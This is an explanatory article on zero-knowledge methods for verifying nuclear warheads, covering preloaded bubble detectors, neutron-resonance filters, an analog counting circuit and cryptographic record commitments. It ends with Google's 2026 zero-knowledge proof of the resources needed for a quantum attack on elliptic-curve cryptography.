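Philippe, Glaser and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma*, explain why an inspector may never discover that the host has rigged the measuring box. The host could tamper with a chip during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. One method alters only the traces of other elements that control how a transistor behaves, a change that tests at the time could not reliably detect. Another makes the chip misbehave only at a certain temperature, so an inspector who tests the box under other conditions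 sees nothing wrong. Choosing one box out of ten at random and taking the other nine apart doesn't help if the host has rigged all ten in a way that nobody can find.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the inspector could supply the box instead. The host would run the test, commit to the result, and then keep the box and take it apart before deciding whether to release the result. But even one light can leak information, because a dishonest inspector could build the box to test for something other than what was agreed, such as whether the warhead contains more than 5 kg of plutonium.

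### Topping up the detectors

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret measurements. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each, and wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without telling him what it is. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He would have counted 100 whatever number Alice had started with, so he learns nothing about it.

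In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles. A machine fires fast neutrons at an object, which blocks some and lets others through to an array of detectors on the far side. The detectors record an image of the object's interior, much like an X-ray. Each detector is a glass tube of gel, with no electronics that someone could rig. The gel is full of tiny droplets of liquid that are ready to boil, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. If the host exposes the detector twice, the bubbles add up, and nobody should be able to tell which exposure produced a given bubble.

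With one template and one object to test, an inspection goes as follows:

1. The parties agree on a target, which is the number of bubbles that a detector would collect in a set time with nothing in front of it.
2. The host puts the template and the object into closed containers.
3. The inspector chooses the angle from which to test them and the positions of the detectors.
4. In private, the host prepares two identical sets of detectors. It exposes each detector to neutrons until the number of bubbles roughly equals the number that the template would block at that position. These bubbles are the preload, and together they form a negative of the template's image. The host covers the detectors so that the inspector can't see them.
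5. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the template and which with the object.
6. They expose the template and the object to the neutrons, each with its set of detectors behind it. Both sides measure the strength of the beam with their own instruments.
7. They uncover the detectors and count the bubbles. If the object matches the template, every detector has reached the target, apart from random variation.

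After a successful test, the detectors no longer hold a secret, so the inspector can pick some of them, reset them by squeezing the gel until the bubbles turn back into droplets, and expose them again to check that they work.

### One detector in numbers

In an example with illustrative numbers, the target for a single detector is 5,000 bubbles. The template lets through enough neutrons to produce 3,200, so the host preloads 1,800. A genuine object then brings the total to 5,000.

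The total is rarely exactly 5,000, because neutrons arrive at random. Counts of independent events that happen at a steady average rate follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The typical spread, or standard deviation, is therefore the square root of 5,000, about 71. About 95% of readings from genuine objects will be between 4,860 and 5,140.

Suppose the host has swapped the warhead for an object that lets through enough extra neutrons to produce 300 more bubbles. The detector reads about 5,300, or 4.2 standard deviations above the target. A genuine warhead would produce a reading that far from the target, in either direction, only about once in 45,000 measurements.

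The preload has to vary at random too. If the host could put exactly 1,800 bubbles into the detector every time, the average total would still be 5,000, but all the variation would come from the neutrons that passed through the object, so the variance would be 3,200. An inspector with 100 readings from this position could typically estimate the variance to within about 14%, which is close enough to tell 3,200 from 5,000. The inspector would then know roughly how many neutrons the warhead lets through at that point, and could do the same for every other detector.

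The solution is to make the preload a Poisson count too, with a mean of 1,800. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has a mean and variance of 5,000, whatever the warhead's design. The inspector could have generated readings with the same distribution without measuring the warhead, by drawing random numbers from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5,000. This procedure is the simulator that the definition of zero knowledge requires. If the host makes the preloads with a neutron source, they automatically have the right kind of randomness.

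### Why the inspector chooses

The swap in this example failed because the fake met a preload made for the template. A cheating host would give the second set of detectors a preload of 1,500 to match the fake. The four possible pairings then give these average readings:

| | Template (3,200) | Fake (3,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Preload of 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Preload of 1,500 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

If the inspector pairs them as the host hoped, both detectors read about 5,000 and the fake passes. Otherwise one reads about 4,700 and the other about 5,300. As with Blum's locked boxes, the host must prepare everything before knowing what the inspector will ask for, so a cheating host succeeds only half the time.

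The parties can repeat the test with new preloads and a new random choice each time. If the measurements are clear enough, the inspector has a 50% chance of catching a cheating host after one round, 75% after two, 88% after three, 94% after four and 97% after five.

An inspector who began by thinking a fake and a genuine object equally likely should be about 67% sure that the object is genuine after one successful round and 97% sure after five. One who began by strongly suspecting a fake would need more rounds. Philippe, Barak and Glaser confuse the chance that a fake passes with the chance that the object is genuine when they write that one successful round leaves a 50% probability that the objects are identical.

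The host could also compromise by using a preload of 1,650 in both sets. The template would then read about 4,850 and the fake about 5,150, each 2.1 standard deviations from the target. A single reading like that could occur by chance, but the inspector would notice the same pattern over many detectors or several rounds.

The parties can test many warheads of the same type together. With 25 warheads and one template, the host prepares 26 sets of detectors and the inspector assigns them at random. If one warhead is fake, it has only a 1 in 26 chance of getting the set made for it, so the inspector has a 96% chance of catching it.

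Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the host's chances of escaping detection if it submits more than one fake. With ten objects including the template, five fakes all get matching preloads only one time in 252. But if everything except the template is fake, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single fake, because only the template's preload has to end up in the right place. If a mismatched object also has a 10% chance of passing because of noise, the host escapes detection 19% of the time.

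In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review by a panel at Sandia, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues considered the inspector's late choice one of the most important parts of the proposal and noted that it would work with other kinds of detectors. They were less sure that the method should be called zero-knowledge. It shows only that the objects match each other, as empty containers also would, so it can confirm that a warhead is real only if the template is a real warhead.

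### What a failed test reveals

If the object doesn't match the preload, the readings differ from the target in a way that depends on the secret image. The designers see this as a deterrent, because a host that cheats risks revealing part of its design. But an honest host that makes a mistake runs the same risk.

Marleau and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the neutron source fails to switch on. The detectors would then contain only the preload, and anyone who saw them would have the complete negative of the warhead. If the source runs slightly too long or too short, part of the negative becomes visible. If the warhead is slightly out of position, the edges of its components show up as detectors with too many bubbles next to detectors with too few. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many inspections.

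The panel also thought that inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trusted it. If the detectors were preloaded for a real warhead, this demonstration would leak information about the warhead's design.

One partial remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them. The inspector could still see that some readings were off target, but not where those detectors had been. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a talk at Los Alamos, suggest using photographic film as a commitment. The parties photograph the covered detectors without looking at them and leave the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private and, if nothing has gone wrong, releases them to the inspector. The inspector compares them with the photographs to make sure the host hasn't changed anything. A host that refused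 to release them would protect its secret but give the inspector reason to be suspicious.

The method is also only honest-verifier zero-knowledge, because it relies on the inspector following the rules. Philippe and colleagues assume the inspector does everything in public view and can only count bubbles. They rule out measuring how radioactive the detectors have become, which might help separate the second exposure from the first. This is reasonable at a site the host controls, but it means guards and procedures protect part of the secret.

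### Simulated fakes

The Princeton group first tested its ideas in computer simulations that track neutrons through an object. The 2012 version used imaginary detectors that count from 0 to 7 and then start again at 0. The host sets each pair of detectors to the same random number. A detector that starts at 5 and records 4 more ends at 1. Each final pattern looks random, but the difference between the template's pattern and the object's shows whether they match. In simulations with a simplified plutonium core, this method detected the removal of 800 g of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead.

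The group then switched to bubble detectors, which already existed. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, from 2013, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated the British Test Object, a set of nested shells about 19 cm across that laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains 7.75 kg of tungsten and no nuclear material. They also simulated a fake in which lead replaced all the tungsten. With a target of 1,000 bubbles and a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of genuine objects, the best test needed only 60 to 65 detectors to catch more than 99% of fakes. The inspector would retest every object that failed, to clear the genuine ones.

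Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The 2014 paper simulated the removal of 543 g of tungsten, 7% of the total, from one part of the outer ring. If the host fills the gap with lead, the difference is smaller still, and Philippe, Glaser and colleagues estimated that the target might have to be 32,000 bubbles for a 95% chance of detection. Higher targets help because the random variation grows more slowly than the count. The standard deviation is 3.2% of the count for a target of 1,000 bubbles, 1.4% for 5,000 and 0.6% for 32,000.

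A fake could also have the right shape and metals but the wrong isotopes. The group planned to use fast 14 MeV neutrons, which cause fission in uranium-235 and uranium-238 at similar rates, although only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The group therefore proposed adding a second source of slower neutrons, and detectors at the sides to catch neutrons that the object scatters or releases by fission. Glaser and Goldston simulated the slower neutrons with two versions of an 8 cm plutonium sphere, one with 93.7% plutonium-239 and the other with 81.2%. Yan and Glaser expect fast and slow neutrons together to distinguish isotopes better than fast neutrons alone.

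### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues carried out the first physical test at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warheads, arranged in patterns under a metal hood. An inch of steel reduces a beam of 14 MeV neutrons by about 44%, and an inch of aluminium by 27%. The source produced about 100 million neutrons a second in all directions, and a slot in a thick plastic shield let out a fan-shaped beam. A single row of seven bubble detectors stood behind the cubes, so the image was seven pixels wide and one pixel high.

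The team counted bubbles in photographs, where some hide behind others. To limit this, it kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles and added up ten exposures of about four minutes, for a total target of 1,191. It tested one pattern identical to the reference and four fakes, and calculated how often a genuine object would produce readings at least as far from the target:

| Object | How often a genuine object would look this different |
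|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 47% of the time |
| Left and right swapped | Less than once in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | Less than once in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 times in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% of the time |

The test clearly caught three of the fakes. The fourth fails if the parties reject any result that a genuine object would produce by chance less than 5% of the time, but that threshold also rejects one genuine object in twenty. With a threshold of 1%, the fake passes. The team had also struggled with this fake in its first run, which Philippe, Goldston and colleagues described in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). The target was then only 154 bubbles, and individual inspections did not always give a clear result, so the team averaged five.

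The readings for the identical pattern showed no sign of how the cubes were arranged, but seven detectors are too few to rule out a small leak. The readings varied by about 51 bubbles, while the random arrival of neutrons alone would account for 35. The team had expected the extra variation. It came from limited data on the detectors and the reference pattern, and longer preparation would reduce it.

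A real inspection would also need more accurate preloads. The team's simplified formula gave preloads that were wrong by up to 2%. In the illustrative detector with a preload of 1,800, an error of 2% is 36 bubbles. That is too small to notice in one reading, where the standard deviation is 71, but the average of 50 readings has a standard deviation of only 10. If every preload were 2% too high, the detectors with the largest preloads would be furthest above the target, and an inspector with enough readings could work out the secret image.

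Ten four-minute exposures take 40 minutes for each object, so five rounds with a template and one object would take nearly seven hours of exposure from a single angle. With a target of 32,000, a single object would take about 18 hours. Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements of each object, whereas a computer can run thousands of rounds of a digital proof. The Princeton team planned to use detectors up to 25 times as sensitive, which would cut the 18 hours to about 45 minutes, but only if it could count far more bubbles in each tube.

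The experiment also left out much of the protocol. The team tested the cubes from one angle with neutrons of one energy and used no plutonium or uranium, so the experiment didn't show that the method can detect a change of isotopes. The team also used no detectors at the sides. They tested every fake with a preload made for the genuine pattern, so they didn't test whether the inspector's random choice works against a host that prepares preloads to match its fakes. The same researchers played both host and inspector, and they knew which patterns were fake.

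The group has continued to work on the detectors. In *Machine Vision for Imaging Bubbles* (2018), Glaser, Philippe and colleagues turned to image-recognition software because of the limits of conventional bubble counting. In *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification* (2022), Jeon, Gilson and colleagues were developing a version of the detectors that produces sharper images.

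## How do later warhead methods differ, and what must inspectors still take on trust?

The Princeton method uses fast neutrons, which distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a host could keep a warhead's weapon-grade plutonium and submit a copy made of reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain. Since 2016, a group at MIT has developed several methods that would detect this swap.

The MIT group's methods rely on resonances, narrow bands of energy at which the nuclei of a particular isotope absorb much more radiation than at neighbouring energies. When a beam passes through an object, the energies missing on the far side show which isotopes the object contains and how much of each. A fake is therefore hard to pass off as a real warhead, but an inspector could learn a great deal about the warhead from the raw data. The group hides this data by putting a second object in the beam, whose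 make-up only the host knows.

### A secret foil

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed doing this with high-energy X-rays. The beam passes through the warhead, whose isotopes absorb some of the photons at their resonant energies. The remaining photons hit a foil containing the same isotopes. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of them and emit new photons, which a detector counts.

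Suppose the detector counts 600 photons at one resonance. The foil alone might have produced 1,000 counts, with the warhead letting through 60% of the beam at that energy, or 2,000 counts, with the warhead letting through 30%. An inspector who doesn't know the foil can't tell which. But if the host replaces the template with another genuine warhead and leaves the foil in place, the count should again be about 600.

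Kemp and colleagues call this a cryptographic hash that needs no electronics or software. Unlike a digital hash, which gives unrelated digests for two nearly identical files, it must give nearly identical counts for two nearly identical warheads, or small differences in manufacture would make genuine warheads fail. If the second object gives a mismatched count of 660, the inspector therefore learns that it lets through about 10% more at that energy than the template does, though not how much either lets through.

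Measurements from different angles make the test sensitive to shape as well as isotopes. In simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements were enough to detect a set of standard fakes. According to slides by Danagoulian, the strongest signal changed by 107 standard deviations when uranium-238 replaced the weapon-grade plutonium, and by 14.6 when a lower grade of plutonium did. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, then tried the method in the laboratory.

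### A negative made of metal

Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, considered the X-ray method good at catching fakes but not fully zero-knowledge. They switched to slow neutrons, with energies of 1 to 10 electronvolts (eV), more than a million times lower than those of Princeton's neutrons. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy.

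Their method examines only the pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the centre of the weapon. The host makes a mask that is thick where the pit is thin and thin where the pit is thick, so that every path through the two crosses the same total thickness of metal. It works like Princeton's preload, with plutonium in place of bubbles. For a pit with outer radius r₀ and inner radius r₁, the mask's thickness at a height y above the centre, where the path crosses the cavity, is

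D − 2(√(r₀² − y²) − √(r₁² − y²))

where D is the total. Take a pit with radii of 5 cm and 4 cm and a total of 8 cm. A path through the centre crosses 2 cm of the pit, so the mask there is 6 cm thick. A path 4 cm higher just grazes the cavity and crosses 6 cm of the pit, so the mask there is only 2 cm thick.

In simulations, the image of a pit and its mask matched that of a flat plate to within the random variation in a test with 100,000 neutrons. That many neutrons are enough to expose reactor-grade plutonium at a confidence of five standard deviations. With many more neutrons, small differences between the images might appear, because neutrons scatter differently in a plate and in a pit.

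The mask hides the shape but not the isotopes, so the host adds a flat slab of secret thickness and composition. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated three combinations:

| Pit and mask (5 cm) | Slab (2 cm) | Average plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| 93% plutonium-239 | 41% | 78% |
| 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 70% | about 98% | 78% |

The detector readings were indistinguishable. An inspector who worked out the average would know only that the pit contained between 70% and 93% plutonium-239. A thicker slab would widen that range.

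The inspector may also learn an upper limit on the pit's mass. Hecla and Danagoulian consider this harmless if the host makes the mask heavy enough. An inspector gains nothing useful from knowing that a pit contains less than 10 kg of plutonium, because about 6 kg is enough for a critical mass. Making the masks is a bigger practical problem, since the host may have to machine a separate plutonium mask for each direction from which the inspector looks.

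### A simpler filter, tested with real neutrons

In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Engel and Danagoulian replaced the shaped mask with a stack of flat plates and the camera with a single detector that records no image. They tested the design with a particle accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. A 50 eV neutron takes about 150 microseconds to travel the 15-metre flight path, and a 1 eV neutron takes about 1,060.

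The researchers had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten to represent plutonium-240. The reference object was a cylinder with 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten, a ratio of 90 to 10. Cylinders with ratios of 50 to 50 and 10 to 90 each failed after about five minutes of measurement. A rectangular block with the same layers as the reference passed when the beam hit it head-on, as the researchers had expected, but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. Cylinders identical to the reference passed at all three angles.

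The inspector must choose the angles at random, so that the host can't design a fake for them, and the host must supply a new filter for each angle. For a single isotope, the fraction of neutrons that gets through is

T = e^(−nσ(x + f))

where x is the thickness of the object along the beam, f is the thickness of the filter, n is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σ measures how strongly each atom absorbs neutrons of that energy. The inspector can work out the sum x + f but not x. If the sum is 50 mm at one angle and 58 mm at another with the same filter, however, the inspector learns that the object is 8 mm thicker in the second direction. Enough such differences would reveal its shape.

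With a new filter each time, inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. In simulations with a realistic pit, 1.8 kg of plutonium in the filter meant that the pit's mass could be anything from zero to well above critical. But if the pit contained an element that the inspector didn't expect, its resonances would show up in the data. The host could hide the element by adding samples of every element with resonances in the measured energy range to the filter.

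Some fakes could still pass if the beam always goes through the object's centre, because hollow spheres with different radii but equally thick walls would look the same from every angle. The inspector would therefore also have to shift the object sideways at random.

The method also requires the host to take the warhead apart first, because the hydrogen in its explosives blocks slow neutrons. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosives in one Soviet design would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. The inspector therefore has to be sure that the pit on the test stand came from the warhead in the container.

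### Counting without a computer

All these neutron methods use a digital recorder. Neither side can be sure what a modern chip does, so the recorder has the same problem as the information barrier. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. They built it from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart.

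When the neutron source fires, a capacitor starts to charge at a steady rate, so its voltage serves as a clock. The circuit starts to accept signals from the detector at one preset voltage and stops at another. It sends all other signals to ground before anything can record them. A row of lights shows the number of neutrons in binary. Only 15 of the parts carry the detector's raw signal.

The team originally called the idea "electric cryptography", but the circuit only limits what the inspector sees. The secrecy still comes from a filter, here strips of uranium 0.5 mm thick.

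In a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a foil of highly enriched uranium stood in for the template and a plate of depleted uranium for the fake. The circuit counted neutrons that arrived 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, when uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and then those that arrived after 95 to 105 microseconds, when neither isotope has a resonance. Dividing the first count rate by the second stops a host from imitating uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons of every energy. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium. The difference, in standard deviations, is

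(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.0081² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

Chance would produce a gap this large about once in a billion tests. But the difference was easy to detect, because the test compared uranium that was almost 92% uranium-235 with uranium that had hardly any. A fake that halved the gap would differ by only three standard deviations, and the team would have to measure four times as long to get back to six.

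The result also comes from only two days of measurements. The team left out data from less stable periods, when the neutron source's output varied by more than 15% in a day. It used flat samples and no plutonium, and did not test fakes with the wrong shape.

The circuit doesn't remove the need to trust equipment either. Someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, and the detector, its power supply and the neutron source also need checking. Kowitt and colleagues suggest a procedure from the 2019 paper, in which the inspector supplies several copies of the equipment, the host takes all but two apart, and the parties use those two. If the inspector has rigged two copies out of ten, the chance that those are the two left intact is 1 in 45. This assumes that the host would recognise a rigged copy when taking it apart, which is more plausible for 500 large parts than for a chip with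 millions of tiny ones.

### Which methods are zero-knowledge?

*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gave the first formal treatment of such proofs. It splits a protocol into a logical layer and a physical layer. In the logical layer, for example, a record-keeper who stores a number and keeps it secret replaces a sealed bin of marbles. Anyone can force the record open, but everyone then learns who did it. Mathematicians can prove that the protocol is secure with such a record-keeper, but they must assume that a real seal works as well, because that is a physical claim that no mathematical proof can establish.

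This approach exposed a small leak in one version of the Princeton group's marble game. Alice has 37 marbles in each cup and first puts the same random number of marbles, from 0 to 999, into each bucket. Bob later counts the combined total, which is between 37 and 1,036. He learns little from most totals, but a total of 37 would show that each cup held at most 37 marbles, and a total of 1,036 that it held at least 37. After enough repetitions, he could work out the number in each cup.

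Fisch and colleagues solve this by preparing a second pair of buckets with 1,000 more marbles in each. Alice uses whichever pair will bring the total to between 1,000 and 1,999, and destroys the other. If the random number is 400, she uses the buckets with 1,400 and Bob counts 1,437. If it is 980, she uses the buckets with 980 and he counts 1,017. Every total in the range is equally likely, whatever the cups contain, so the game is perfectly zero-knowledge.

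This version also makes cheating harder without requiring extra measurements of the secret objects. Alice prepares 50 sets of buckets, Bob opens 49 to check that she filled them properly, and they use the remaining set. Bob also decides which bucket goes with which cup. Alice has at most a 1 in 100 chance of passing off unequal cups as equal, compared with 1 in 2 for a single round of the original game.

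In 2015 Philippe and colleagues adapted the usual definition of zero knowledge to objects more simply. Every object with the claimed property must produce observations with the same probability distribution or, in the weaker statistical version, with distributions too similar to tell apart. Princeton's bubble counts meet the statistical version if the preloads are accurate and the inspector follows the rules. The MIT methods compare as follows:

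| Method | What the inspector measures | What hides the secret | What the inspector can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and colleagues | Photons from the foil | The foil | The combined effect of warhead and foil |
| Hecla and Danagoulian | An image and neutron energies | A shaped mask and a slab | An upper limit on mass and a range for isotopes |
| Engel and Danagoulian | Neutron energies, no image | A flat filter, new for each angle | Combined mass and isotopes, and any unexpected elements |
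| Kowitt and colleagues | Two neutron counts | A flat filter | The combined effect of object and filter at two energies |

Only Hecla and Danagoulian's method has a serious claim to be zero-knowledge in the strict sense, and so far only in simulations. The claim depends on how the total thickness and composition are chosen. If the parties fix both in advance, the inspector could produce the expected reading with a flat plate, so the real reading reveals nothing new. If the host chooses them to suit the pit, the reading depends on the secret and gives the inspector some information, even if that information is useless. Engel and Danagoulian say their system is not a zero-knowledge proof and aims to protect most useful information, but not necessarily all of it.

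For a treaty, this may be enough, provided that small leaks don't add up over many inspections.

### Who says the template is real?

None of these methods can show that the template is a warhead. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Sandia panel worked through the Princeton design in September 2014. The panel saw no way to do without a warhead that the inspector already trusted, and thought that this trust might be hard to establish.

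The usual proposal is to take the template from a deployed missile. Hecla and Danagoulian describe inspectors visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a warhead at random. The inspectors can expect it to be real because a country that put fakes on its missiles would give up its own deterrent.

A host that expected such visits might still put fakes on a few missiles. The Sandia panel suggested picking several warheads and checking that they match. If 40 of 400 missiles carry identical fakes, a single random pick has a 10% chance of being fake, but three picks have less than a 0.1% chance of all being fake, and a mix of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison. This argument is weaker for weapons that a state keeps only in storage, because a fake in a bunker doesn't leave a missile unarmed.

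The inspectors then have to make sure nobody swaps the template on its way to the test site. Both sides guard it and seal its container. Some seals contain randomly scattered reflective particles, which form a pattern nobody can reproduce after breaking the seal. For the MIT neutron methods, the host also has to remove the pits out of the inspectors' sight, in a room that nothing can enter or leave. The host puts the pits in marked boxes and everything else in unmarked ones, and the inspectors check the unmarked boxes with a Geiger counter. If any of these steps fails, the inspectors may be comparing two fakes, even if the measurement is perfect.

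In Princeton's method, the parties need the trusted template at every inspection, so they may have to guard it for years. The Sandia panel asked whether a test could instead compare today's object with the template as it was when the treaty began. Glaser and colleagues later proposed a way to do this with a commitment. The host punches a card with 12 numbers describing the warhead's gamma rays and 208 arbitrary bits that serve as the key, and the parties record the card's SHA3-512 hash. They check the card once against a trusted warhead. At later inspections, they use the hash to confirm that the host is using the same card. In a trial, the system correctly accepted a 4.5 kg plutonium ball in all 100 measurements. But it relies on an information barrier, and Glaser and colleagues say that nobody has yet successfully authenticated such a barrier.

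The panel also pointed out that a treaty has a wider audience than a cryptographic proof. Other countries may want to know that the host and inspector haven't colluded, so both parties may want evidence they can show to others, which a zero-knowledge proof normally doesn't provide.

### Commitments to records

Perry and Zhukov use cryptography to check a state's records of its warheads without measuring the warheads at all. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that give its location, status and parts, what was done to it and who did it. Whenever something happens to a warhead, its owner does the following:

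1. It writes a new entry that includes the hash of the previous one.
2. It sends the other state a commitment to the entry.
3. It sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted time or that dismantlement happened at an approved site.

The other state can't tell which commitments belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals it can ask the owner to open parts of some entries. For example, if the United States opens the location, the operation and the link to the previous entry, Russia might learn that a warhead underwent maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, and which earlier commitment belongs to the same warhead. It can then compare this with satellite images. To fake the entry, the United States would have had to invent it before knowing what Russia would ask, and keep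 it consistent with every other entry in the chain.

Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype. Preparing each proof takes about 37 minutes on one computer, while checking it takes about 23 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the largest load they consider, the state preparing the proofs would need about 260 such computers running continuously. The state checking them would have to store only about 22 GB over 30 years.

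Because neither country trusts the other's hash functions, the system uses an American one and a Russian one and joins the two results. Changing a committed entry would require finding a collision in both at once. But the combination doesn't hide the data any better, because a flaw in either function that let someone work back from a hash to the data would still expose it. The proofs also depend on public parameters generated at the start. Anyone who kept the secret random values used to make these parameters could forge proofs, so the two states would have to generate the parameters jointly.

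A larger problem is that records can follow the rules, and pass the proof, without being true. Perry and Zhukov assume that each country's own inventory database is accurate. They argue that keeping a false second set of records would be risky, because the state might lose track of real weapons or a rival's satellites might expose the lie. These risks give states a reason to be honest, but a warhead that was never entered in the database would produce no commitments. Perry and Zhukov therefore expect a treaty to need inspections as well.

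### What a match leaves out

A match with a template doesn't show how powerful a warhead is, how reliably it would explode or whether its missile would reach the target. The MIT neutron methods examine only the pit, so a warhead with a genuine pit and useless detonators would pass. This matters little to an inspector who wants the plutonium out of the arsenal, but it matters to a government deciding whether to give in to a nuclear threat.

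The host also doesn't have to know how to build the warheads it presents. Fisch and colleagues note that the prover's advantage in a physical proof is access to the object, whereas in many digital proofs it is knowledge of a secret. A state that had inherited its warheads from another country would pass the same tests as the state that designed them.

The procedures also assume that the host wants to show it is giving up weapons. The host lets inspectors visit its missile bases and share custody of a warhead, and it dismantles its declared weapons after the test. A state making a threat would want to keep its weapon, so it would have more to lose from letting a rival near it. It might also prefer to keep the rival uncertain. The Sandia panel noted that a host might fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to maintain uncertainty, and recalled that Saddam Hussein said he wanted Iraq's neighbours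 to think he had nuclear weapons.

A new and secret capability also lacks a template. Inspectors accept a warhead from a missile as genuine because they already believe the country has working nuclear weapons. The state with a hidden way into its rival's port computers has no earlier example that the rival accepts, so it would have to prove that the method itself works on the ports' software.

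## What happened when a real attack capability was proved in zero knowledge?

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing team published a zero-knowledge proof about an attack it had discovered and was keeping secret. Researchers had proposed such proofs for security flaws before, but had mostly tested them on flaws that were already public. About two weeks later a security firm forged a proof that beat Google's. Nine weeks after Google's paper, a French researcher published designs that needed about the same resources to run as Google's secret ones.

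The attack targets elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's traffic. A private key is a secret number of up to 256 bits. The matching public key is a point on a curve, which the owner computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Working back from the point to the number would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps. An algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 could do it quickly, but only on a quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

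Researchers estimate how large a quantum computer would have to be using two main counts. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory, and each consists of many physical qubits that together correct errors. Toffoli gates are operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1, and they account for most of the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that breaking a key on Bitcoin's curve takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier designs needed more than 2,200 qubits and about 200 million gates, or 1,100 qubits and more than 100 billion gates.

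### Why Google withheld its circuits

A quantum circuit is the list of operations that a quantum computer performs. Google's team had published such circuits in full before, including those for attacking RSA. This time it argued that defenders and attackers need different information. Cryptocurrency developers need to know how much computing an attack would take, because they may put off the slow and costly switch to new cryptography if they think the danger is remote. They can decide when to switch without seeing the circuits, which mainly help someone who wants to carry out the attack.

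Babbush and colleagues compared this with normal practice in computer security, where people who find a flaw give the owner time to fix it before publishing the details. Software companies usually get a few months. Replacing a whole blockchain's cryptography is much harder, so the team thought it reasonable to keep the circuits secret for longer.

But publishing only the numbers could also have done harm. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an exaggerated claim that someone can almost break it is itself a kind of attack. The team wanted sceptics to be able to check its claim. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that Google had discussed the matter with the US government. They also urged other research teams to publish in the same way.

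The team was less united than the announcement suggests. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding the improvement about a year earlier and planning to publish it as usual, until others questioned whether that was wise. The proof was a compromise, which Gidney accepted readily, partly because he had long wanted to publish a zero-knowledge proof.

### What Google proved

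Google proved two statements, one for each version of its design. According to the first, Google has a circuit with a particular SHA-256 hash that

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits,
- performs at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates on average,
- contains at most 17 million operations of all kinds, and
- gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit itself.

The other version uses more qubits, up to 1,425, but only 2.1 million Toffoli gates. The published hashes commit Google to two particular circuits. The hashes hide the circuits even without a random key, because nobody could guess a file that lists millions of operations.

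Each circuit performs only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. A full attack repeats this step 28 times and needs some further operations, which the proof doesn't cover. The team chose this step because it accounts for nearly all the computing resources the attack needs and because an ordinary computer can test it.

A tester can check the point-addition circuit on an ordinary computer by running it on one input at a time and comparing each result with the correct sum. Ordinary computers usually can't simulate large quantum circuits, because a quantum computer can hold an enormous number of combinations of bits at once. The attack does apply this circuit to many points at once, but adding points is ordinary arithmetic, so the circuit never has to hold more than a few combinations when it is given a single pair of points.

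### Test inputs taken from the circuit

If Google had known the test inputs in advance, it could have built a circuit that worked only on those. To rule this out in a published proof, it used the Fiat–Shamir transform to generate the inputs with a hash function.

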